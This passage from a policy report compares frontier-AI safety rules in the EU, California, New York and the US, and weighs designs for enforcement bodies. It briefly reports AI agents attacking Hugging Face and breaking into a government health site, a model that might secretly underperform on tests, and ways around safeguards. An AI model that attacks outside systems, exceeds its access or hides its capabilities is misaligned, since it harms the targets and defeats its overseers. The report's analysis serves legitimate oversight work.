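| Risk assessment | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Broadly as in California | Catastrophic risk | Monitoring of cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Required, including attempts to defeat safeguards | Developer describes its own tests and publishes a summary of results | Broadly as in California | Reports on models' risks | Monitoring during training and deployment |
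| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Developer describes its approach and how far outsiders took part | Broadly as in California | Audit by a licensed organisation | Outside auditor or evaluator |
| Security of model weights | Detailed minimum measures | Developer describes its practices | Broadly as in California | Unclear | Nothing specific |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, as the governor announced in December 2025 | Defines critical safety incidents; deadline unclear | To the company's board only |
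| Published safety framework | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full text, with limited redactions | Required | Required | None |
| Conditions for withholding release | Developer must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | None beyond the developer's own framework | Broadly as in California | Unclear | None |

#### Outside testing

Only the Code requires outsiders to test the model itself before release, although the entries for outside testing look similar. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and testers must get suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than the confidentiality agreement that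 let OpenAI block some of METR's conclusions. A developer can release a model without outside testing if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the draft federal act, licensed auditors would check whether companies comply with the transparency requirements. A developer could pass this audit by publishing an accurate account of a dangerous model. The accord's auditors would check whether a company's controls work as intended, but Business Standard notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

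#### Security of model weights

Model weights are the parameters that a thief would copy to steal a model. The Code requires developers to protect them against, at minimum, a group with no existing access to the company and capabilities comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The developer must also defend against insiders and any other attackers it expects. It must encrypt the weights, keep a register of every copy, review who has access at least every six months, and isolate the model so that it cannot copy itself out.

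The Code exempts any model less capable than an open-weight model from its security requirements, which is sensible because a thief could download the better model. California sets no minimum level of security, but it requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights and to do what they described.

#### Incident reporting

The definitions of an incident matter more than the deadlines. In California, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then, the thief may have had the model for months. The Code treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

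OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. A developer following the Code would have had to report it by 25 July. California's deadline would have been 4 August, but because the attack killed and injured nobody, California would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so.

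Neither text deals well with outages. The Code requires developers to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible". If Model A failed for a day and then recovered, its developer could argue that there was nothing to report.

#### Publication and help for defenders

In California, the public can read a developer's whole framework, except for passages the developer removes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Under the Code, the Commission's AI Office receives the complete framework, but the public may get only a summary. A common requirement should give officials the complete framework and the public a version with only such passages removed, since officials need the confidential details and outside researchers may notice errors that officials miss.

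The draft federal act would also require developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software controlled access to their frontier models for cybersecurity work, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The other texts lack this duty, which would let maintainers look for flaws with the same tools as an attacker.

### From identifying a risk to accepting or refusing it

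The Code requires a full risk assessment before release, and another whenever something seriously undermines the reasons for considering the model safe. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Suppose a developer has trained a model above the EU compute threshold (all figures in this example are invented). The Code requires every developer to assess four risks, including cyber offence, so the developer writes a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into hospital networks and lock patient records.

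The developer then gathers evidence about past attacks on hospitals, tests the model, and works out the steps an attacker would take. The model scores 47 on the hacking test from the earlier examples, where a score of 50 means a model can break into a typical hospital's network. The developer estimates that releasing the model without safeguards would create a 2% chance per year of an attack costing more than €500 million.

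The developer must compare these results with the criteria in its own framework. The Code requires measurable tiers of capability for this risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This developer's tiers begin at 30, 50 and 80, and its framework requires strong safeguards from 50 upwards. Under the framework, the risk of a €500 million attack is acceptable only below 0.5% per year.

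The Code requires a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and attackers can get around safeguards. The developer adds five points to the model's score, which raises it from 47 to 52 and puts the model in the tier that needs strong safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests for attacks and installs filters, which together stop 90% of attempts in testing. If the risk falls in proportion, it drops from 2% to 0.2%. But the developer assumes that the safeguards would stop only 70% of real attempts, since attackers may be cleverer than the testers. The risk is then 0.6%, which is above the developer's limit, so it must not release the model in this form.

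The developer then restricts the hacking functions to security researchers whose identity it has checked. It estimates that this halves the remaining risk to 0.3%, repeats the assessment and proceeds. By the time of release, it must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the office receives an interim version and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer does not need the office's approval to release the model.

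A rival with an identical model could set its limit at 1% instead of 0.5% and release the model after the first round of safeguards. The rival would have to justify the higher limit, and the AI Office could find the justification weak, but the Code contains no figure to compare the limit with.

### Agreement without an acceptable level of risk

The texts agree on some substantive points. The Code, SB 53 and the accord all cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical dangers. The Code and SB 53 also cover models that escape human control. Under all five texts, developers are expected to examine their models' dangers and put safeguards in place, and all except the accord provide for a published document of some kind. Governments could make this much a common requirement without greatly changing their laws.

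The Code, the accord and SB 53 all describe how safe a model has to be in words, without a numerical limit on risk, so two developers could use the same words and accept very different risks. The Code requires "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" safeguards, and the accord calls for "robust" controls. SB 53 gives numbers for the severity of a catastrophe but not for its probability, requiring only that the risk be foreseeable and material.

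Suppose ten models are in use for ten years, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If each model's yearly risk is 0.01%, the chance falls to about 1%. A developer could describe either yearly risk as acceptable under the Code, although a regulator would have good reason to challenge the higher one.

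The draft federal act might narrow this gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the act would define. The definition would be a real advance if it set a measurable level or named someone to set one. If it required only reasonable mitigation, developers would still choose the level until a court disagreed.

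SB 53 instead makes developers follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises not to release a model that scores above 50 on a hacking test, releasing such a model breaks the law. But a developer that promises only to consider the score carefully has much less to comply with, so the law may discourage firm promises. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

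New York moved in the same direction. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that version with one aligned with California's law. They also repeat, almost word for word, a Californian finding that the legislature intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. The stated purpose of both laws is therefore mainly disclosure.

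An authority should set the acceptable level of risk itself, but probably not as a yearly probability, because nobody can measure a risk of 0.01% for a new model. It could instead require stronger safeguards at each higher level of capability and specify how to test them. For example, a model that can break into a typical hospital's network might need safeguards that a team of outside experts can't defeat in 200 hours. The 200-hour figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but every developer would face the same test, and officials could raise the figure if attackers later succeeded.

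### Expert opinion and later evidence

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts which safety measures they thought would work. They drew a list of measures from existing literature, narrowed it to 27 with the help of a workshop, and invited 303 people to rate them. The 76 who replied specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks, or discrimination. They rated each measure against four kinds of systemic risk and chose the ten they thought would work best together.

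The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest agreement across the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the company's own tests | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
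| Risk committees, internal audit and similar arrangements | 59–79% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits in their ten measures. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. But some cautioned that auditors lack standard methods, that a company assessing its own model has a conflict of interest, and that regulators could receive more incident reports than they can use.

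Limits set by a third party are the only measure in the table that none of the five texts clearly contains. A majority supported them for every kind of risk, though support was weaker than for incident reporting.

The survey records opinion in 2024 and has several limitations. Only a quarter of the 303 experts invited replied, so even 91% agreement represents about 69 people. About six respondents worked in industry and about eight specialised in critical infrastructure. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. Most importantly, Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them. The answers therefore cannot show how well a measure would work under a weak regulator or a voluntary accord.

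Later events provide some evidence, though none of it measures how much harm a requirement prevented:

- Disclosure seems to have helped in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after the victim made it public. That sequence does not prove that the announcement led to the discovery.
- Testing before release revealed GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in time for OpenAI to restrict it. But OpenAI also found that it probably could not catch a model that secretly underperformed, so testing is better at finding a danger than at ruling one out.
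- The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet it later ordered Anthropic to suspend access after reports of a way around them.

A common requirement should test safeguards against persistent attackers, because a refusal rate for single requests makes safeguards look stronger than they are. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, which leaves an 8.5% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI's monitors may stop an attacker after the first few.

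Better evidence will take time. The Commission could not enforce the duties in Article 55 until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The RAISE Act is not yet in effect. Regulators could learn faster by recording near misses and which safeguard stopped each one.

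### Requirements that follow from dependence

The Code covers dependence on AI models only briefly. Samwald and colleagues list the number of business users and unreliable performance among the possible sources of systemic risk, and they tell developers to consider risks to critical sectors. But a developer can drop outages from its list of systemic risks if the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chapter does not require developers to keep a service running, warn users before withdrawing a model or help them move to another. The Code may even cause an outage, because it requires developers to withdraw or recall a model when necessary to keep risks acceptable.

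SB 53 does not cover the problem either. A failure at Model A might cost more than $1 billion, but it would not involve a weapon, a crime or a model evading control. Financial regulators can require some continuity measures through their rules on suppliers, but those rules do not protect hospitals or power companies. An AI authority would therefore need its own requirements. Model A illustrates what each requirement would achieve and cost (all figures are invented).

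#### Continuity plans

A continuity plan sets out how a service will keep running when something fails. For Model A, it might include a duplicate in another data centre, a separate route for internet traffic, and an earlier version of the model that can take over if an update goes wrong. The separate route could keep the service available during a failure like Cloudflare's in 2025, which cut off two rival AI services at once. The earlier version matters because an exact duplicate would repeat any error in the model itself.

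Suppose Model A runs on 400 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A duplicate running all year would cost about $7 million, or 6% of the $120 million that the forty banks pay for the service. If a day-long outage costs the banks and their customers $50 million, and the duplicate prevents one every two years, it saves an average of $25 million a year.

The developer would save far less. It loses about $330,000 in fees for each day of outage, which averages $165,000 a year, so it has little reason to buy the duplicate unless its customers insist. The banks could share the cost for $175,000 each, but each bank may hope that the others will pay. This is a good case for a legal requirement, though only for critical services, since duplicating less important ones would waste chips.

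#### Notice before withdrawal

Each bank needs three weeks to test another model's fraud scores. If rival developers can take on only five banks at a time, moving all forty takes eight rounds, or 24 weeks. One month's notice would therefore be far too short, but six months would be just enough. Customers also need notice of major updates and the option to keep using the old version while they test the new one.

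Keeping Model A's 400 chips running for six months would cost about $3.5 million. The banks' fees would cover most or all of this at first, but this income would fall as banks left. The developer would also need to keep engineers on an old product and could not use the chips for a new one. A developer that ran out of money could not keep its promise of notice, so the authority could require it to place the $3.5 million in a protected account.

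The requirements must include an exception for developers that discover a serious risk, because they cannot wait six months. Where possible, the exception should cover only the dangerous functions. A service that accepts payment records and returns a fraud score is hard to use for hacking, so it might safely continue while the developer shuts down general access to the model. If the developer has to switch off everything, it should tell the authority immediately so that officials can warn the banks.

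#### Portability

Portability means customers can take what they need to another supplier. A bank would need its past payment records, the score Model A gave each payment, its instructions to the model and its test cases. It would not need the model's parameters, which the developer could keep secret. A common format for requests and answers would also reduce the amount of software the bank has to rewrite.

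If portability shortened testing from three weeks to one, all forty banks could move in eight weeks instead of 24. The developer could then give less notice, but banks could bargain for better prices at the developer's expense because leaving would be easier. The developer may also worry that rivals will train their own models on the exported scores. Contracts can forbid this, but a breach would be hard to detect.

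A format that suits today's models might be inconvenient later, so the authority should standardise only the parts that customers use for critical services. Portability also does not fix errors that the old and new models share, which Kim, Garg and colleagues found to be frequent.

#### Stress tests

Bank supervisors use stress tests to find out whether banks could survive a recession or market crash. An AI authority could test whether critical services would survive the loss of a model. The survey by Uuk and colleagues includes a similar measure, a safety drill in which a company practises its emergency plan. The drill was not among the eight measures that stood out, and a drill inside one company would miss the main problem in Model A's case.

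Suppose twenty-five of the forty banks have arranged the same rival model as a backup, and the other fifteen have no backup. Each of these twenty-five tests its backup alone and finds it works, but the rival has spare capacity for only fifteen banks. If the authority had all forty banks stop using Model A at the same time, ten of the backups would fail, leaving twenty-five banks without fraud screening instead of the expected fifteen.

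A second test could look for correlated errors. The authority would send each bank the same invented records of a new type of fraud and count how many banks approved the payments. This would be cheaper and safer than a shutdown, since the banks could run it on copies of their systems.

The main drawbacks of a joint shutdown are the disruption and the risk of causing a real failure. To limit these, the authority could hold it early on a Sunday, with Model A ready to be restored, and start with a few banks. It should publish only general results, because a list of banks without backups would help criminals.

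#### Safety spending in proportion to importance

A rule modelled on the extra capital that G-SIBs must hold would require developers to spend more on safety as their models became more important. Uuk and colleagues included a related measure, which would devote a significant fraction of a company's staff and computing resources to safety, but it also fell outside the leading eight.

The argument for such a rule is that developers bear only a small part of the harm they might cause, as the outage example shows ($330,000 compared with $50 million). An authority could require a developer to spend 5% of a model's revenue on safety and reliability if 5% of a critical service depended on the model, and 10% of revenue if 20% of the service did. At the higher rate, Model A's developer would spend $12 million a year, enough to pay for the duplicate and leave $5 million for testing and repairs.

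But a developer could easily count ordinary product development as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more pleasant to use. A company might also spend $12 million on research into biological weapons when its customers needed a second data centre. And a developer that found a cheaper way to prevent failures would not benefit from it.

This makes a spending rule the weakest of the five requirements. The authority should instead require results in proportion to a model's importance, such as a maximum length of outage, and ask developers to report their safety spending. Inspectors would then have a reason to look more closely at a developer that reports a very low figure.

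### The risk of a common blind spot

If common requirements lead every developer to use the same test, all developers will miss any danger that the test misses. The accord might add to this risk, because its signatories have agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus practices into their frameworks.

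Common rules can require a result without dictating the method. The Code partly does this. Its introduction says that a developer may find a better way to achieve the same safety, and developers can replace a listed security measure with another that meets the same objective. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed list of questions.

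However, letting every developer choose its own test has a drawback. Suppose five developers each build a model with the same hidden danger, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it (invented figures). Under the table's assumptions, different tests fail independently, and a developer releases its model if its test doesn't detect the danger.

| Testing arrangement | Chance that at least one dangerous model is released | Chance that nobody notices the danger |
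|---|---|---|
| One shared test | 20% | 20% |
| A different test for each developer | 67% | 0.03% |
| The shared test plus a different one for each developer | 13% | 0.006% |

With separate tests, someone almost always notices the danger, but one of the other developers will probably release its model anyway. Using both kinds of test makes it more likely that someone notices and less likely that anyone releases a dangerous model. If developers also had to share their findings, and all of them stopped when one found a danger, a dangerous model would be released only if nobody noticed the danger. The true benefit would be smaller than these figures suggest, because real tests often fail for the same reasons.

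The authority should therefore set a minimum test for all developers, require each to add one of its own, and pass on warnings quickly. It should also be careful about letting developers skip work. The Code lets them skip some of it if a new model appears as safe as an earlier one that has already passed. If the earlier model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or do the work it skipped. That is too long if a real attack showed the earlier model to be unsafe, since the newer model may have the same weakness.

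## Checking compliance and enforcing it

A safety requirement does little unless someone can check whether developers meet it and act when they don't. In the summer of 2026, the US government acted case by case. It made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Claims Journal reports that both companies thought these demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. According to TechCentral, Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that the company said had no rules or protocol.

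On 4 August the White House went over a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials would not publish it. A developer that was not at the meeting could not look up which tests its model would face.

### Three designs for an enforcement body

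#### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its own industry under government supervision. FINRA does this for US brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists the essential features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the organisation does. The rules have the force of law, and a member that disputes a decision can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing.

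In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and is now its chair, proposed a body of this kind for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would set benchmarks and treat any model that reached certain scores as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

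Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Claims Journal reports that AI companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger part in setting standards, but that the tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role were unclear. The SEC has no particular knowledge of AI, but Fortune (2026) points out that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

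#### A public agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on 10 June for a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to The Decoder, qualified third parties would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or pull one already on the market. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers should hire at least one independent evaluator and publish regular reports on their overall risk. Public officials would therefore base their decisions mostly on evidence from private experts.

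Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government already had the power he wanted to give an agency, but used it without the tests and procedure he had proposed.

On 10 November, Australia's government said it would legislate safety duties for all frontier AI companies operating in the country and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting among the duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that break them. The government has not published a draft law, a start date or the threshold for which companies are covered.

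#### An industry body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the name and a target launch date of late 2026 or early 2027.

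The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also mentions public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

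The Authority would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. Its founders have not decided whether it would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to test the most complex models.

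| | Supervised self-regulatory organisation (Hassabis) | Public agency (Amodei) | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The organisation, under federal oversight | Congress and the agency | The Authority, which three developers are founding |
| Who tests | The organisation, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Qualified outside evaluators | Undecided |
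| Who can block a release | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass to enter the US market | The agency | No blocking power announced |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Developers hire the evaluators | Presumably the member companies |
| Position in early December 2026 | Draft executive order stalled | A proposal in the US; Australia plans a regulator | No launch reported |

### The power to block a release

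The three companies' proposals differ more than their leaders' statements suggest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and all propose bodies that could limit access to dangerous ones. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal cannot block deployment, while Anthropic's proposal lets the government block or reverse it. If an evaluator can only report its findings, the developer still decides whether to release a model that failed testing.

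The power to block a model's release matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall afterward. It also gives developers a reason to hand over what testers ask for, because they must pass the tests to enter the market. A developer that has already released its model gains from delaying the tests.

A review just before release would still miss some dangers, including internal agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Thomas would also require models used only internally to pass safety tests. That seems right for models that could attack other organisations, though testing would need to start before training ends.

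Blocking Model A, the forty banks' fraud-screening model, is a bad way to enforce its continuity requirements. Suppose its developer never built the duplicate service that the rules require. On the invented figures used earlier, blocking the model for a day would cost the banks and their customers $50 million, about 150 times the roughly $330,000 in fees that the developer would lose. It would also cause the outage that the rule was meant to prevent. The authority should instead fine the developer, order it to build the duplicate by a fixed date and stop it from taking on new critical customers until it has done so.

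Creating a testing body would not remove the government's existing powers. TechCentral points out that an administration could still use export controls against a model that had passed every test under Hassabis's plan. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, has called the June order "a standing policy tool" against any company that becomes inconvenient. A law that sets up a testing body should therefore specify when officials may override the body's decisions and require them to give written reasons.

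### What a tester needs

#### Access and time

Developers currently decide what testers can see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes access as discretionary, covered by a non-disclosure agreement and renegotiated for each release. A developer can therefore turn away a tester whose last report it disliked. With a statutory right of access, testers would no longer depend on developers' permission.

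Hassabis's wording, "up to 30 days before release", sets a maximum for the review but no minimum. A developer that submitted its model on a Friday and released it on Monday would comply. Even the full 30 days could be too short. A review lasting the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice would take 28 calendar days. If the testers found a fault on the last day, only two days would remain for the developer to fix it and the testers to check the fix. A better rule would give testers a minimum period and restart part of it whenever the developer made a major change.

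#### Expertise and security clearance

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. A body with 150 of them would spend about $150 million a year on pay, before buying any computing time. The US civil service cannot pay salaries that high, which is one of his main arguments for a self-regulatory organisation. He concedes that Congress could in theory let a public agency pay the same salaries and take money from the industry, but says it has never given a direct regulator these freedoms.

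Examiners testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may need classified information to judge its answers, and the answers themselves may be dangerous. FINRA's examinations have never produced a finding of that kind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The new body would also hold unreleased models from every leading developer, making it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, so it would need security at least as strong as the developers' own.

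Clearances shrink the pool of testers, because foreign nationals cannot get them for the most sensitive cyber and biological work. Thomas notes that the SEC also lacks the staff and facilities to handle secret information. He would rather turn part of CAISI into the supervising agency and keep it in the Commerce Department. Under any design, it would help to have cleared government staff run the few tests that need secret information, and to have outside researchers run the rest and publish their methods.

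#### Independence

Testers also need to be able to report bad results without losing future work. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI developers that pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. The comparison is a good one, but payment was only part of the problem, because banks could also choose whichever agency offered the highest rating. An authority could keep AI developers from choosing their evaluators this way by collecting the fee from the developer and assigning the evaluator itself.

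Thomas goes further and would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. If US customers spent $300 billion a year on computing (an invented figure), a charge of 0.1% would raise $300 million. No single developer could threaten the budget by withholding its share. He would have the statute set upper and lower limits on the charge, so that the body would neither run short of money nor grow unchecked.

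### Audits

Checking compliance requires auditing companies as well as testing models, because a developer can score well on tests it chose and still ignore its own rules when a deadline approaches. An audit examines whether the company did what it was supposed to do. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits.

Auditors will start sooner under the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same day. These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, but outsiders will learn only whether each company has an auditor unless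 the companies publish their auditors' findings.

An audit is more useful when it checks specific promises. If a developer's framework ties safeguards to a test score, the auditor can list the models released that year, look up each score, and check when the developer installed and tested the safeguards. If the framework is vague, the auditor might accept a record of one meeting as evidence of compliance.

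The auditor also has to look at enough cases. Suppose a developer made twenty releases and updates and broke its rule in two of them. An auditor who checked five of the twenty at random would have a 45% chance of finding at least one breach. Checking ten would raise the chance to 76%. Financial auditors rely on samples because a bank makes millions of transactions, but an AI developer makes few enough major releases for an auditor to examine them all.

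Documents may also omit important information. Thomas would separate the staff who audit developers from those who design tests, and let the auditors examine everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. He also suggests that each company appoint safety officers, who would need a licence from the self-regulatory organisation before they could sign off an evaluation. An officer who signed a false statement could lose the licence, which would also rule out similar work at another developer. Officers would also sit on a cross-company committee that reports directly to the organisation's board, so they could raise a warning without first going through their own managers.

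Auditors and inspectors rely heavily on developers to disclose what went wrong. Australia's government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. An official review made 18 recommendations, including to consider compulsory reporting within fixed deadlines and to explore legal protection for people and companies that report incidents and near misses. Developers would have an incentive to report incidents if the penalty for failing to report one were much larger than the penalty for the incident itself.

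### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It does not approve models before release, but it has most of the powers of the agency Amodei wants once a model is on the market:

- It can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The developer may have to provide access to the model and its source code.
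- It can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer that breaks its duties, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a request to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

The Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Receiving a request does not mean a company is accused of anything, and a company that answers fully may hear nothing more. Its reply does go on record, however, so if an evaluation later shows that a developer's safeguards never worked as the reply described, the Commission can act on the false answer as well as on the faulty safeguards.

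Developers that signed the code of practice have already told the Commission how they intend to comply, so officials can compare their conduct with the code. Those that did not sign have to explain their own methods, which officials will need longer to judge. Reviewing replies from 30 companies will also take up the time of the few experts who would have to evaluate a dangerous model. The Commission should start with developers of models with systemic risk, because a stolen model needs an immediate response, while a missing copyright policy can wait a month.

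### Penalties

The AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American states set fixed amounts. The table shows how these rules apply to a developer with $40 billion in turnover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | In dollars | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.2 billion | 3% |
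| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| New York RAISE Act, as the governor announced it in December 2025 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | $3 million | 0.0075% |

The maximum penalty in the EU equals about eleven days of the developer's turnover, and the maximum in California about thirteen minutes. The gap is narrower for a smaller company. A developer with a turnover of €300 million would face a maximum of €15 million in the EU, or 5% of its turnover, because the alternative limit of 3% would be only €9 million.

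A fine deters a company if the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it is greater than the profit from breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping a month of safety work would earn the developer an extra $500 million (an invented figure). The full European fine would deter it only if the chance of paying was above about 42%. Even if California proved 400 separate violations, the developer would still gain $100 million.

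This comparison probably makes the state laws look weaker than they are. A finding that a company broke its own safety framework could drive away customers, encourage lawsuits and embarrass its board. The comparison could also make the European fine look stronger than it is, since regulators seldom impose the maximum and a developer could spend years in court before paying. But with a penalty of $1 million, nearly all of the deterrence depends on how customers, litigants and others react. States that want to keep a fixed penalty could let courts add any profit the company made from the violation.

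Larger fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what a developer can pay, or when a company expects to be far ahead of its rivals by the time it loses in court. An order to stop selling a dangerous model is a much stronger threat. Under Thomas's proposal, the self-regulatory organisation would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and the government supervisor would handle suspensions and substantial fines.

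### The record of voluntary promises

Sixteen companies have accepted eight AI commitments that the White House first announced in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on how well its public disclosures showed that it had kept the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little above half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

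A company that scored zero may have protected its models well but published nothing about it. Secrecy about security is more defensible than secrecy about the other commitments. But the companies had made these promises to the public, and the public had no way to tell which companies were careful. Outside auditors with access to confidential records could find out.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a company can change a promise that becomes hard to keep. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk is similar.

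Anthropic's change means that the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. There is still a reasonable argument for the change. If one company stops and its rivals do not, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, from a developer that may take less care. A legal duty would bind the rivals too. Companies sometimes make costly decisions without one, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Such decisions give the public some protection, but only while each company's leaders want to keep making them.

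In November, six governments and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises. In December, King Charles launched ten principles for AI that several companies helped draft. The principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement, and no company has formally signed them.

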